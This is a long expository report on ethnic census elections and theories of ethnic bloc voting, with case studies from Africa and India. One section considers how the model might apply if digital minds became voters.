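# Ethnic census elections as a model for voting by humans and digital minds

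## What an ethnic census election is

In what political scientists call an ethnic census election, nearly all voters back the party of the ethnic group they were born into, so each party's share of the vote is close to its group's share of the population. Suppose that 60 percent of a country's voters belong to one ethnic group and 40 percent to another, and that each group has its own party. If almost everyone votes for their own group's party, the larger group's party will win about 60 percent of the vote at this election and the next, whatever the candidates promise and however well the government has performed. Sri Lanka, Northern Ireland and Guyana are the standard examples.

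The 1991 presidential runoff in Benin, in West Africa, came close to this pattern. According to *Democracy in Divided Societies* (Horowitz 1993), the winner took nearly 90 percent of the southern vote and the loser nearly 94 percent of the northern vote. If southerners cast a share *p* of all votes, the winner's share is roughly 0.90*p* + 0.06(1 − *p*), which exceeds one half when *p* is above about 52 percent. Anyone who knew in advance how loyal each region would be could have predicted the winner from the number of voters in each.

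Donald Horowitz, a political scientist and law professor at Duke University, did field research in several countries of this kind: Guyana, Trinidad, Malaysia, Sri Lanka, Nigeria and Ghana. Conroy-Krutz (2016), in *Competing cleavages in sub-Saharan Africa?*, traces the phrase "the election as census" to his book *Ethnic Groups in Conflict* (1985). Koter, in *King Makers*, reports two narrower definitions from that book that give the phrase its content. Ethnic parties are those that "derive their support overwhelmingly from an identifiable ethnic group (or a cluster of groups)" and serve that group's interests (p. 291). Ethnic voting means supporting the party identified with one's own group, whoever the candidates are (p. 320).

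Both definitions depend on where the votes come from, so under Horowitz's, a party's name and manifesto don't determine whether it is ethnic. The political scientist Kanchan Chandra instead counts a party as ethnic only if it openly appeals to ethnicity. Koter finds this too restrictive, because many African countries outlaw ethnic parties, and a party there can serve one group for decades without naming it.

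### The basic terms

An *ascriptive trait* is a characteristic that people acquire by birth or origin and that others treat as unchangeable, such as descent, race or mother tongue. People convert to other religions and learn other languages, but where a society regards religion or language as fixed at birth, others may still count a convert as a member of the group he left. This report uses *ethnic group* in Horowitz's broad sense, for any group defined by ascriptive traits, so the term covers race, language, religion, tribe and caste. Most comparative political scientists follow Horowitz, although Chandra would restrict the term to groups in which descent alone decides membership.

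*Bloc cohesion*, the share of a group's voters who support the party identified with that group, determines how well the population table predicts the result. If the 60–40 country has two parties and cohesion is 95 percent in both groups, the larger group's party gets 57 percent of the vote from its own group and 2 percent from the other, for a total of 59 percent. For the smaller group's party to win while keeping its own 95 percent, more than a fifth of the larger group would have to vote for it. With the same group sizes but cohesion of 70 percent in both groups, the result narrows to 54–46, a margin that a corruption scandal or a bad harvest could overturn.

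Cohesion is harder to measure than to define. *Measuring Ethnic Voting*, a study of ways to quantify the link between group and vote, separates a perspective based on groups, which concerns how far each group votes together, from one based on parties, which starts from the premise that conflict between groups plays out through parties. Benin's 1991 election provides a figure of each kind. The runoff percentages show how united each region was. For the first round, Horowitz reports that each of the three main candidates drew between 70 and 80 percent of his support from his home region. This describes the make-up of each candidate's following, but not how many people in his home region voted for someone else.

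The distinction matters most when a group has two parties of its own. Its members may split evenly between them, so cohesion behind either party is low even though nobody votes for another group's party. Horowitz counts such systems among the problem cases because each party still draws its support from a single group.

A *permanent minority* is a group that can vote freely but has no realistic prospect of joining a winning majority. In most democracies, the losers of an election can hope to win people over before the next one. A permanent minority can't, because the people it would have to win over belong to the other group and will not change their votes. Horowitz (2014), in *Ethnic Power Sharing*, writes that an ethnic party with a majority of votes and seats can dominate minorities "seemingly in perpetuity". This can happen even when elections are scrupulously fair.

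The opposite case is the *fluid interest group*, a set of voters united by a particular interest, whose members and allies change from issue to issue. Tenants and dairy farmers are examples. A tenant who buys a flat leaves the group, and a dairy farmer may side with the trade unions on import tariffs but against them on the minimum wage. Such voters can infer little from losing one vote about whether they will lose the next.

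### How closely real elections fit

Few electorates vote like the one in the 60–40 example. Conroy-Krutz used 2011–2013 data from the Afrobarometer, a large public opinion survey, to study 132 ethnic groups in 27 African countries. Only 30 percent of respondents felt close to the party that was most popular in their own group, while 53 percent felt close to no party. Among those who did name a party, 63 percent named their group's favourite. Two-thirds or more of all members shared a party in only four of the 132 groups. The most united group, the Malinké of Guinea, reached 77 percent.

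However, the survey asked about attachment to a party, and people without one may still vote with their group, so the figures probably understate how often members of a group vote together. Even so, the figures and an index that Koter reproduces both show that the census label describes one end of a scale. On that index, ethnic identity accounts for over a third of vote choice in Benin, Zambia and Kenya and for less than a fifth in Botswana, Senegal and Mali.

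Conroy-Krutz's second, more basic reservation is that an election campaign can make people more conscious of their ethnicity, whereas a census records groups that already exist. The share of voters who think of themselves first as members of a group may therefore be partly a result of the election that is supposed to measure it.

Scholars disagree about particular countries too. Ferree (2004), in *The micro-foundations of ethnic voting*, writes of "ethnic census outcomes" in South Africa but asks what might erode them. Parris, in *Ethnic Voting*, argues that current theories of ethnic voting neither explain nor predict how people vote in Guyana, one of the standard cases.

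### Horowitz's range of divided societies

How closely a country's elections resemble an ethnic census depends on what else divides its people. Horowitz places societies on a range from fluid to severely divided. In fluid societies, the descendants of immigrants have blended into the general population, as many have in the United States and France, or groups live together with little conflict, as the English, Welsh, Scots and Irish do in Britain and Australia. Severely divided societies include Sri Lanka and Northern Ireland.

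Horowitz later defined a severely divided society as one where ascriptive divisions matter more in politics than alternatives such as social class, a few groups contend for power at the centre, and those groups have a history of antipathy. In the regions where ethnic conflict is most intense, he counts 78 countries that had at least one serious incident between 1980 and 2010. He thinks many of them would meet the definition.

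Horowitz places Switzerland, Canada and Belgium in the middle. Their ethnic groups, such as Dutch and French speakers in Belgium, have strong political aspirations and deal with one another as groups, but several conditions have softened the effects. Outside forces have historically encouraged the populations to hold together. Religion, class and often region compete with ethnicity for voters' attention, and the party systems reflect those other divisions. Ethnic issues also emerged late, after parties had formed around older disputes, so party divisions never fully matched ethnic ones. Horowitz also thinks it significant that all three countries are federations.

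In Sri Lanka and Northern Ireland these conditions are missing. Birth identity does not alternate with other issues as the main political concern, outside forces are neutral or deepen the division, and the parties divide along ethnic lines. For that reason Horowitz warns against drawing lessons for severely divided societies from Switzerland or Canada. Moderately divided societies can also be discontented. Two decades later Horowitz listed Belgium, with Northern Ireland, Bosnia and Burundi, among the places where majorities resent their power-sharing arrangements more than minorities do.

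Countries can also move along the range. After the Second World War, relations were hostile and at times violent between Thai and Chinese people in Thailand, and between Taiwanese and the Mainlanders who had moved to Taiwan. Horowitz observes that several decades later, conflict had become much less likely and intermarriage more common than is typical of deeply divided societies. The categories were as ascriptive as before, so inherited divisions do not have to remain political.

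### Digital minds as possible voters

A *digital mind* is a hypothetical or future computer-based mind with a plausible claim to moral or political standing. If some digital minds could vote, the electorate would contain a new division, the *human/digital line*, between biological humans and minds that run on computers. At first sight, a voter's side of the line looks like an ascriptive trait, since nobody chooses which side to start on and crossing over looks impossible. The relative size of the two groups would then matter a great deal, and the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom have predicted that digital voters could become a supermajority.

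Elections in a society of humans and digital minds might become counts of the two groups, with one side in permanent opposition. Digital minds might also disagree among themselves about taxes, energy and war as much as humans do, and form alliances with different humans on each issue. No election has yet included a digital voter, so any prediction is an inference from human cases.

Human societies have also fought over who belongs to the electorate, and a group can lose an election by being excluded from it as well as by being outvoted. Horowitz notes that new democracies in divided societies have to decide who is a citizen before they can count anyone's vote, and that Estonia's citizenship law after independence disenfranchised 42 percent of the population.

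Democratic theory has two main principles for deciding who should get a vote. Under the *all-affected principle*, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it, while under the *all-subjected principle*, everyone legally bound by the decision should. Theorists devised both with humans in mind, and both give odd results when applied to machines.

The all-affected principle needs a further condition: the voter must be a *political patient*, a being whose interests deserve political concern for its own sake. Government regulation affects AI systems, and a goal-directed program has interests in the thin sense that some events further its goals and others frustrate them. But a virus also has interests in that sense, and nobody proposes to give viruses the vote.

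What makes something a political patient is open to dispute. One possible criterion is autonomy, the capacity to form and pursue a plan of life. A sufficiently advanced AI system would qualify, but this criterion also implies that young children's interests deserve no political concern, which is hard to accept. The capacity for conscious experience is a more plausible criterion. It would give an AI system no claim to political concern until the system can have experiences, and no one knows whether any machine ever will.

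The all-subjected principle instead leads to conditions about what a being can do. On its most formal reading, a voter needs only legal personality, the status of having legal rights or duties. Legislatures and courts can give that status to almost anything, and have given it to rivers in New Zealand and India. A stricter reading also requires the voter to be able to comply with the law and to recognise it as legitimate. Compliance is difficult because laws are vague, conflict with one another and keep changing, but a sufficiently capable AI system could probably manage it. Recognising the law as legitimate is a moral judgment, and it is much less certain that a machine could make one in the relevant sense.

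A reasonable account of who should vote would require both patiency and agency, so the hard cases are beings that have only one. A machine might suffer but be incapable of political judgment. Like an animal, it would have interests worth protecting but no use for a ballot. Another machine might reason impeccably about justice but feel nothing, and so have nothing of its own at stake. Some kinds of digital minds could therefore qualify for the electorate while others did not.

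### The legal position in 2026

As of October 2026, no state lets AI systems vote in public elections. The closest steps have been symbolic or tentative. Saudi Arabia announced in 2017 that it had made a robot named Sophia a citizen. The European Parliament passed a resolution on 16 February that year asking the European Commission to consider "electronic personality" for sophisticated autonomous robots, but the European Union has not created such a status.

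In the United States, by contrast, at least three states have excluded AI from legal personhood by statute. Idaho's 2022 law (House Bill 720) also excludes environmental elements, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects. North Dakota's 2023 law (House Bill 1361) adds a similar exclusion to the state's general definition of a person. Utah's 2024 law (House Bill 249) forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI and for other things, including plants, land, bodies of water and the weather. In Ohio, House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would bar AI systems from personhood and also declare them nonsentient.

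These bans affect voting only indirectly. Companies are legal persons but can't vote in parliamentary elections, so legal personhood alone would not give an AI system the vote. The bans matter more under the formal reading of the all-subjected principle, which gives a being without legal personality no claim to a vote, whatever its capacities. They would exclude machines whether or not they were conscious, and a later legislature could repeal them by simple majority.

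## Why people vote with the group they were born into

Political scientists disagree about why people in an ethnic census election vote for their own group's party. Voters may want standing for their group, they may want jobs and services that only the state can provide, or they may know too little about the parties to choose on any other basis. These explanations can all fit the same election result, but they differ on what would make voters leave their group's party and on what would have to be true of a new division in the electorate before people voted along it.

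### Group worth and ownership of the state

Horowitz's explanation is psychological, and Chandra (2003), in *Why Ethnic Parties Succeed*, traces it to the social identity theory of the social psychologist Henri Tajfel. Tajfel argued that people draw part of their self-esteem from the groups they belong to. In his best-known experiments, in the early 1970s, schoolboys divided small sums of money between other boys. They knew only each recipient's code number and his membership of a group that the experimenters had made up. The boys favoured their own group, and many gave it less than they could have if that widened its lead over the other group.

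In *Ethnic Groups in Conflict*, Horowitz applies this idea to groups that live under one government. Colonial rule often gave one group earlier access to schools and salaried work than its neighbours, and after independence the groups had to compete within a single state. Members of each group judge their worth by comparing themselves with the other group, and those who have fallen behind fear domination. Groups also compete for recognition as the country's rightful owners. One may claim to be the original inhabitants, as Malays do in Malaysia, and regard the others as guests. Disputes over an official language or a state religion become bitter partly because people take the outcome as a sign of whose country it is.

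On this account, a voter needs to know only which party belongs to his group. He wants his group to rank no lower than its rivals, and to control the state or at least stop a rival from controlling it. A party that promises good government for everyone doesn't offer him that. Norris and Mattes (2003), in *Does Ethnicity Determine Support for the Governing Party?*, summarise Horowitz's view that voting expresses group identity, party loyalties are long-lasting, and other social divisions become secondary. A voter may therefore have good reason to support his group's party even when it is certain to lose.

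Social pressure also keeps people voting with their group. Horowitz cites surveys from the 1960s in Guyana, Trinidad and Ghana, where parties often drew 80 to 90 percent of their votes from one group. Voters who crossed over to another group's party risked intimidation and even violence. Some voters may therefore have stayed with their own group's party out of fear rather than pride.

Chandra objects to Horowitz's claim that ethnic politicians find "a ready-made clientele", because people with a strong group identity often don't vote for their group's party. Only 20 percent of Scots voted for the Scottish National Party in 1992 and 1997, although over 60 percent told surveys that they felt more Scottish than British, or not British at all. Horowitz could reply that Britain is not a severely divided society, but that reply works less well for South Africa. The Zulu-based Inkatha Freedom Party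 won a majority of Zulu votes in Natal in 1994 and 1999, but not in the provinces of Gauteng and Mpumalanga.

Norris and Mattes used Afrobarometer surveys conducted in 12 African countries between 1999 and 2001 to test how much ethnicity affects support for the governing party. Language or race predicted support in most of the countries, even after they controlled for age, education, class, poverty and political opinions. Ethnicity had no significant effect in Lesotho and Botswana, whose populations are linguistically more uniform. In many countries, opinions about the government's performance also influenced party support, which is hard to explain if a vote only expresses identity.

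### Patronage and counting leaders

Chandra offers an explanation that doesn't depend on voters caring about their group's standing. It applies to what she calls a *patronage-democracy*, a country with competitive elections where the state controls access to jobs and services, and elected politicians can decide case by case who gets them. India is her main example. A law may entitle every poor family to a housing loan, but if a politician decides whose application goes through, he can trade his approval for votes.

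Chandra argues that politicians can make this trade even with a secret ballot, which should let a voter accept the favour and then vote for someone else, because they find ways around the secrecy. In Senegal's 1993 elections, officials counted the ballots and posted the results separately at each polling station, which served about 200 voters, so a local patron could check whether a village had voted as agreed. In municipal elections in New Haven, Connecticut, a voter could support a party's whole slate by pulling a single lever, while choosing candidates from both parties took much longer, so observers could tell from his time in the booth whether he had split his vote. Voters also have little reason to believe that the ballot is secret where officials bend most other rules.

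A single vote gives a voter little bargaining power, because it almost never changes the result. Voters therefore do better by bargaining as a bloc, even though the favours still go to individuals. Chandra compares joining a bloc to buying a lottery ticket, because most members receive nothing after any given election but have a better chance than outsiders. Blocs also suit politicians, who can give one member a job and lead all the others to think their turn may come.

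Tenants or farmers could bargain in the same way, but Chandra argues that the blocs are ethnic because voters judge politicians by whom they have helped before, and usually know little about those people beyond their names and appearance. A surname, an accent or a face often reveals a person's ethnic origin, but seldom their income, occupation or opinions. Even a surname that began as a job title stops indicating occupation after a generation or two. The writer Ardeshir Vakil, for example, has a surname that means "lawyer".

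Voters see politicians give out favours by ethnic group and expect this to continue. They therefore vote for politicians from their own group, who favour the group in return because they expect no support from anyone else. Each side's expectations prove correct, so neither has a reason to change.

A voter in this position can compare parties by counting the members of his own group among their leaders and former ministers, since these people are likely to hold office if the party wins. He learns much less from the party's programme. He then counts his group's members in the electorate to judge whether a party can win or influence who wins. If it can do neither, it will have no favours to distribute, so he should vote for another party even if he likes this one best. Chandra differs here from Horowitz, who holds that voters can find loyalty to a party rewarding in itself, even when it loses.

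Chandra developed the argument by studying the Bahujan Samaj Party (BSP) in India between 1984 and 1998. The BSP mainly sought the votes of the Scheduled Castes, more than 400 castes that Hindu society historically treated as untouchable and that make up 16.5 percent of India's population. It appealed to them in the same way in every state, under the same electoral system, but its results varied widely. In Uttar Pradesh, an average of 59 percent of Scheduled Caste voters supported it over five parliamentary elections. In a second group of states, its share of their votes ranged from 18 percent in Haryana to 47 percent in Jammu and Kashmir. In the largest group of states, it won almost no support from them.

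To find out why, Chandra compared three states, drawing on over 200 interviews with politicians and party workers, her own observation of election campaigns, and voter surveys from 1996 to 1998:

| State | Scheduled Caste politicians in the parties | BSP's prospects of power | Scheduled Caste support for the BSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uttar Pradesh | The BSP gave more posts than its rivals to Chamars, the majority of the state's Scheduled Castes | Good: alliances made it a contender, and it joined three coalition governments | Majority |
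| Punjab | The BSP mainly promoted Chamars, who were a minority of the Scheduled Castes there | Limited: it failed to form alliances | Moderate |
| Karnataka | Other parties had already promoted many Scheduled Caste politicians | Not decisive, since voters had little reason to prefer it | Negligible |

Karnataka is the most revealing case, because the BSP should have gained at least some following there if caste pride had driven the vote. Parties with no special commitment to the Scheduled Castes kept their votes by promoting Scheduled Caste politicians. Chandra argues that a party's ability to promote new politicians depends on its internal rules. People who already hold party posts resist giving them up, and newcomers can replace them more easily where members compete for posts than where the leadership hands them out.

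This evidence fits Chandra's account well, but she tested the theory in the same Indian states she had built it from, though with new data. She also applied it to three other parties, all Indian, and acknowledges that it has not yet been systematically tested in other countries.

### South Africa's "racial census"

South Africa's elections after apartheid allow a more direct comparison of the explanations. Houle, Kenny and Park report in *The Structure of Ethnic Inequality and Ethnic Voting* that over four general elections the African National Congress (ANC) typically won around 80 percent of the black vote. The Democratic Alliance and its predecessors won at least as large a share of the white vote. These figures describe the first decades after apartheid, and the ANC lost its parliamentary majority in 2024.

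Commentators called such elections a "racial census", often assuming that racial identity itself explained the result. Habib and Naidu criticise analysts for relying on this explanation. Race and vote are linked, but the link doesn't show why people voted as they did.

Ferree used South African data to test three explanations. Voters might support a party to align themselves with the movement that represents their group. They might choose the party whose policies they prefer, with race mattering only because members of the same racial group tend to want similar policies. Or they might be unsure what each party would do in office and use race to guess. Ferree found little support for the explanations based on identity and policy, and considerable support for the one based on information.

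In the informational account, voters judge a party by its image, meaning the group they think it serves. A black voter might want jobs and safer streets, have no particular wish to express a racial identity, and be disappointed with the ANC. He might share many of the DA's aims. But if he thinks of the DA as a party for white people, he will doubt that it would look after him in power, and he may stay with the ANC for that reason alone.

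Chandra's voter also uses ethnicity to make up for missing information, but wants to predict who will receive individual favours. The South African voter in the example wants to predict how a party would govern. He could reason the same way in a country with an honest civil service, so bloc voting doesn't require patronage.

Some evidence suggests that economic interests matter more than Ferree's result implies. *Postliberation Politics*, a study of the 2009 national election, combined census and voting data for South Africa's wards. Higher incomes and more secure employment predicted a shift from the ANC to the DA, and the estimated effect of race on support for the main parties fell when the analysis let the effect of income vary by race. However, ward data can't show which individuals changed their vote.

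A larger study avoids that problem by comparing individuals. In *Coethnics Covote in Africa*, Müller-Crepon and Bormann (2026) paired Afrobarometer respondents from 28 countries with others from the same country. They estimated that two people who shared a mother tongue were 17 percentage points more likely to intend to vote for the same party, after allowing for other things they had in common, such as where they lived and how well off they were. This was at least four times the effect of any other social division they examined. A smaller effect remained even among people in the same village or neighbourhood.

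Müller-Crepon and Bormann also looked for the reason members of a group voted alike. Neither greater trust in their own group nor shared opinions about the country's problems and the government's performance consistently explained it. This agrees with Ferree's result and counts against simple versions of the identity and policy explanations. The evidence isn't decisive, because people can want recognition for their group without trusting its members more than they trust others.

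### Measuring how far groups vote apart

Comparing many countries requires a measure that works for any number of groups and parties. The political scientist John Huber developed four in *Measuring Ethnic Voting*, published in 2012. The two that start from groups use the *electoral distance* between them:

*r* = √[½ Σ (*a* − *b*)²]

Here *a* and *b* are the shares of the two groups that support a given party, and the sum runs over all parties. The distance is 0 if both groups divide their votes the same way, and 1 if each gives all its votes to a different party.

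Suppose one group splits its vote 40–35–25 among three parties and another splits 25–35–40. The differences are 0.15, 0 and −0.15. Their squares add up to 0.045, half of that is 0.0225, and the square root gives a distance of 0.15, so the groups vote much alike. If they split 80–20–0 and 0–20–80, the distance is 0.8.

Huber calculates a figure for a whole country by weighting these distances by group size. One of his measures, *group voting fractionalization*, is the average electoral distance between the groups of two randomly chosen voters. The distance is zero if both voters belong to the same group. In a country divided 60–40, two random voters come from different groups 48 percent of the time. With two parties and 95 percent cohesion in both groups, the electoral distance is 0.9 and the country scores 0.48 × 0.9, or about 0.43. If cohesion in both groups is 70 percent, the distance falls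 to 0.4 and the score to about 0.19.

The party-based score differs from the group-based score when a group has two parties of its own. If each group in the 60–40 country splits its votes evenly between two such parties, the group-based score is about 0.34, but the party-based score is 0.48, the same as if each group had a single party. Belgium resembles this case, because you can tell a voter's language group almost perfectly from his party, but each language group has several parties.

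Huber's other two measures, of *polarization*, give the highest scores to countries with two groups or parties of equal size. A country with two equal groups, each loyal to its own party, scores 0.5 for fractionalization and 1 for polarization. With five such groups, fractionalization rises to 0.8 and polarization falls to 0.64. Which measure to use depends on whether one expects more trouble from many groups or from a contest between two big ones.

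Huber applied the measures to surveys carried out in 43 countries between 1995 and 2006, and found less ethnic voting under *proportional representation* than in majoritarian systems. Under proportional representation, parties win seats roughly in proportion to their votes, while candidates in majoritarian systems usually have to come first in a district to win a seat. Many scholars had expected more ethnic voting under proportional representation, because even a small group can elect its own party. Huber's result was clearest for the measures that rise with the number of groups.

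He argues that this happens because proportional systems make it easy for every kind of party to form, including several that compete for the same group on other issues. In a 2004 survey in Spain, only half of Catalan voters supported either of the two main Catalan parties. In majoritarian systems, a small group can gain influence by voting together for a large party. In a 1999 survey in Bangladesh, 89 percent of Hindus supported the Awami League, a party friendly to minority rights, while Muslims were more divided. Where groups live in separate regions, as in Nigeria, a party can also win districts by appealing to the group that dominates them.

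Huber found less ethnic voting under proportional representation but does not claim that the system caused the difference. Countries might have chosen it because their ethnic divisions were already mild, although he considers this unlikely because scholars usually recommend it for divided societies. Houle and his colleagues found the same pattern, but Müller-Crepon and Bormann found that electoral institutions made no substantial difference to the effect of shared ethnicity in Africa. The benefit of proportional representation may therefore depend on conditions that many African countries lack.

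### Inequality between and within groups

An electoral system applies to a whole country, but groups in the same country can differ greatly in how united they are. Houle and colleagues looked for an economic explanation in surveys of 200 ethnic groups in 65 countries between 1995 and 2014. They calculated the electoral distance between each group's members and everyone else, which ranged from 0.01 for Uzbeks in Kyrgyzstan to 0.777 for Afrikaners in South Africa.

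They then measured two kinds of inequality. *Between-group inequality* is how far a group's average income is from that of the rest of the population in either direction, so a group with twice the average income of the others gets the same score as a group with half. *Within-group inequality* is the Gini coefficient of income among the group's members, which is 0 if all have the same income and approaches 1 as a few people receive nearly all of it. For African countries, where many people earn little in cash, the researchers used ownership of a radio, a television and a motor vehicle instead of income.

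Groups that were much richer or poorer than others voted more distinctively, but only if their own members were fairly equal. The effect weakened as inequality within the group rose, and it was no longer statistically significant above a Gini coefficient of about 0.37, a level that around three-quarters of the sample fell below. In Mozambique, the three main groups differ sharply from others in average wealth but are also very unequal internally, and their ethnic voting scores are among the lowest in the study.

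Houle and colleagues suggest several reasons why members of a group vote together when they are all equally poor. The members want similar policies, identify more strongly with one another, and move in the same social circles. Politicians can also reach them cheaply, for instance by building a school in their neighbourhood. In a group that contains both landlords and labourers, the labourers may have more in common with labourers elsewhere. In the survey data, rich and poor groups disagreed more about redistribution when the gap between them was wide and inequality within them was low, which supports the link to policy.

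This finding does not necessarily contradict Ferree. Where most black people are poor and most white people are rich, a party's racial image is also a good clue to its economic policies, so voters who rely on it may be voting in their material interests. Richer groups also voted together as inequality between groups grew, which suggests resentment among the disadvantaged isn't the whole explanation.

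The study compares different groups rather than following the same groups over time, so it cannot show that a change in inequality would change how a group votes. Causation could also run the other way if a group's party wins power and enriches its supporters. Houle and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the result, partly because a poor group enriched this way would move closer to the others in income.

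### What would weaken bloc voting

If Horowitz is right, better information about the parties should do little to weaken bloc voting, because voters already know which party is theirs. Bloc voting should weaken when people stop measuring their group against others, or stop seeing elections as a contest over who owns the country. Because these attitudes change slowly, Horowitz favours electoral rules that force politicians to seek votes from other groups, which gives them a reason not to offend those groups.

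On Chandra's account, voters would have less use for a patron if private employers offered more of the jobs, or if fixed rules decided who received a loan or a hospital bed from the state. Stable parties would also reduce ethnic voting, because voters can learn as much about a candidate from a familiar party label as from his surname. Other parties can also win over a group by promoting its politicians, as in Karnataka, but voters would then still be choosing a party by counting how many of its politicians belong to their group.

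Chandra also expects politicians to change the categories that voters count. Most people belong to several ethnic categories at once, such as a caste, a religion and a language group, and a politician who would lose a contest between castes may win one between religions. After 1998, the BSP began to court the upper castes it had excluded. Chandra therefore thinks that elections decided by counting heads can remain uncertain.

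On Ferree's account, a party could win voters from another group without changing those voters' identity or policy views. It would have to convince them that it would govern in their interest, perhaps by choosing different leaders or running a city well. This could happen faster than group attitudes or the economy could change, although rival parties would have good reason to reinforce the party's old image.

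The findings on inequality imply that bloc voting should weaken as the incomes of a group's members diverge. But Houle and colleagues warn that party loyalties may lag behind economic change by as much as a generation. Black Americans still voted overwhelmingly for the Democratic Party after decades in which a growing black middle class had made the group more unequal.

Huber suggests that proportional representation could divide the black American vote sooner, because a socially conservative party and a socially liberal one could both support affirmative action and compete for black voters. The effect would depend largely on who else voted for these parties. If each drew its voters from a single group, as Belgium's parties do, that group would be less united, but few people would vote across ethnic lines. The parties might also compete by taking harder positions against other groups, a process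 known as outbidding.

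## When inherited traits do not decide votes

Theories of bloc voting usually start from groups that already matter in politics, but most inherited differences never become politically important. In Northern Ireland, voters divide mainly by whether they are Catholic or Protestant, while the difference between Presbyterians and Episcopalians, who are both Protestant, has almost no political importance. To explain why some differences matter and others don't, the political scientist Daniel Posner studied two peoples who are rivals in one country and allies in the neighboring one.

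### Chewas and Tumbukas

In 1891, the British South Africa Company drew an administrative boundary along a line of low hills, without regard to who lived there. It now separates Zambia from Malawi and cuts through the lands of both the Chewa and the Tumbuka. In *The Political Salience of Cultural Difference*, Posner (2004) treated the border as a natural experiment, in which an accident of history places similar people under different conditions. The two peoples have long supported rival parties in Malawi and the same party in Zambia.

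In July and August 2001, his team interviewed 180 people in four villages, one Chewa and one Tumbuka on each side of the border. Each group's two villages were within 15 kilometres of each other. People in all four grew maize and groundnuts and lived about eight kilometres from a paved road.

The interviewers first asked what made Chewas different from Tumbukas. People in both countries mentioned language, dances and marriage customs. Tumbuka parents traditionally ask a daughter's suitor for seven cows, for example, while Chewa parents ask for a chicken. Among those who could name any difference, Zambians named 1.66 on average and Malawians 1.70. But the two countries differed sharply on voting and marriage:

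| Answer | Zambia | Malawi |
|---|---|---|
| Others here would not vote for a presidential candidate from the other group | 21% | 61% |
| I would not vote for such a candidate | 24% | 45% |
| I would not marry someone from the other group | 24% | 55% |
| People here frown on such marriages | 6% | 38% |

The gap between the countries remained after Posner controlled for tribe, sex and age. The number of cultural differences a person could list had no significant effect on any of these answers.

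He attributes this to the size of each group relative to the national electorate. Chewas make up 28 percent of Malawi's population and Tumbukas 12 percent, but only 7 and 4 percent of Zambia's. In both countries, the national government controls most jobs, roads and licences, so a politician needs a following large enough to win the presidency or to put pressure on whoever holds it. Either group is large enough in Malawi, but neither is in Zambia, where the two groups and their neighbours in the east together make up just over 20 percent of the population.

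Politicians in the two countries behaved accordingly. In Zambia's 1991 election, President Kenneth Kaunda appealed to Chewas and Tumbukas together as Easterners. He won 74 percent of the vote in Eastern Province and 16 percent in the rest of the country. Within the province, his support was similar in the Chewa districts (75 percent) and the Tumbuka districts (81 percent). In Malawi three years later, Chewas overwhelmingly supported the party of Hastings Banda, a Chewa, and Tumbukas supported a party with a Tumbuka leader.

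Posner considers several other explanations. Historians have traced the hostility in Malawi to Scottish missionaries, who gave Tumbukas much better schooling than other missions gave Chewas, which helped Tumbukas get a head start in government jobs. But the same missions worked in Zambia, where the gap in schooling was almost identical. Both countries were British colonies with the same electoral system, and both had periods of one-party rule.

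Banda is harder to rule out as a cause. He governed Malawi from 1964 to 1994, favoured Chewas and discriminated against Tumbukas. Posner replies that this doesn't explain why Banda exploited that particular division. Posner thinks Banda saw that the Chewa could become a majority if he added other groups to them, and Banda did tour other regions telling people they were really Chewa. This explanation is plausible, but a comparison of two countries can't show how Chewas and Tumbukas would have got on under a different president. Group size also explains attitudes to marriage less directly than it explains voting. Political rivalry may have spread into private life, but Posner had no data over time to test this.

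He also tested whether a division needs any cultural basis. The Lakeshore Tonga, another people in Malawi, live on both sides of the boundary between the Northern and Central Regions. Interviewers asked 30 of them in the north to choose between a non-Tonga presidential candidate from the north and a Tonga candidate from the Central Region. Forty-six percent chose the northerner, and 38 percent said they would rather marry a fellow northerner. The sample is very small, but the answers suggest that some people care about an administrative boundary as much as about shared descent.

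### Tribe and language in Zambia

Zambia and Malawi differ in many ways besides the size of their groups. *Institutions and Ethnic Politics in Africa* (Posner, 2005) avoids this problem by studying one country, Zambia, whose political system changed twice. Zambia has about 70 tribes, and most Zambians also belong to one of four large language groups: Bemba, Nyanja, Tonga and Lozi. Each tribe falls within a single language group, so a person can be Bisa by tribe and Bemba by language. Posner told MIT News that he noticed that this mattered when people complained to him that Bembas were running the government. The officials they meant described themselves as Bisa, Lunda or Mambwe.

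Colonial rule accounts for much of the language groups' present size. In a separate study of the groups' origins, Posner notes that before colonial rule, Bemba speakers were less than a tenth of the population and lived far from the sites of the mining towns they later dominated. The colonial state, missionaries and mining companies all helped merge smaller languages into a few large ones.

Zambia held multiparty elections after independence in 1964, allowed only one party from 1973, and returned to multiparty elections in 1991. Under one-party rule, everyone knew who would be president, and voters could only choose which member of the ruling party would represent them locally. Most people in a rural constituency spoke the same language, so the candidates often differed in tribe but not in language. In multiparty elections, control of the national government was also at stake. Voters associated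 each party with its leader's language group, which mattered more to them than the local candidate's tribe.

Candidates adapted quickly. In 1973, half of those who had run in the previous election stood in a new constituency, partly because the boundaries had changed. Nineteen times as many candidates moved into a constituency where their own tribe was the largest as moved out of one. When multiparty elections returned in 1991, the two numbers were almost equal.

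To find out whether voters changed too, Posner estimated how members of different tribes had voted by comparing rural election results with the tribal make-up of each constituency. In one-party elections, 72 percent of voters from the largest local tribe supported a candidate from that tribe, compared with 38 percent of other voters. In multiparty elections, the figures were 68 and 52 percent, so the gap fell from 34 points to 16. The multiparty estimates probably overstate tribal voting, because the candidate of the locally favoured party often happened to come from the largest tribe.

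Individual contests show the importance of party more directly. Emmanuel Kasonde, a prominent Bemba politician, won 91 percent of the vote in the Bemba-speaking constituency of Malole in 1991. He stood for the Movement for Multiparty Democracy (MMD), which voters came to regard as a Bemba party. He then joined the National Party, which voters associated with Lozi and Tonga speakers, and in a 1993 by-election he won 24 percent and lost to an unknown candidate. In Chingola, two well-known politicians ran against each other in 1991 and again in 1995, after both had changed parties. The MMD won 84 percent of the vote with one as its candidate and 86 percent with the other.

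Ethnicity mattered more in some places than in others. In the towns, a candidate's tribe made little difference under either system. Where no party represented the local language group, voters tended to support the ruling party. Even Bemba speakers are less than 40 percent of the population, so a party that wants to govern has to win votes from several groups. The *Zambia Electoral Analysis Project* notes that few Zambian parties have ever been truly mono-ethnic.

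Parties sometimes dealt with this by presenting themselves differently in different places. The National Party campaigned on national unity in most of the country, but among Lozi speakers it used the Lozi translation of its name, the Sicaba Party. Lozi speakers recognised this as the name of a Lozi nationalist party from the early 1960s, but to other Zambians it was only a translation.

### Traits and categories

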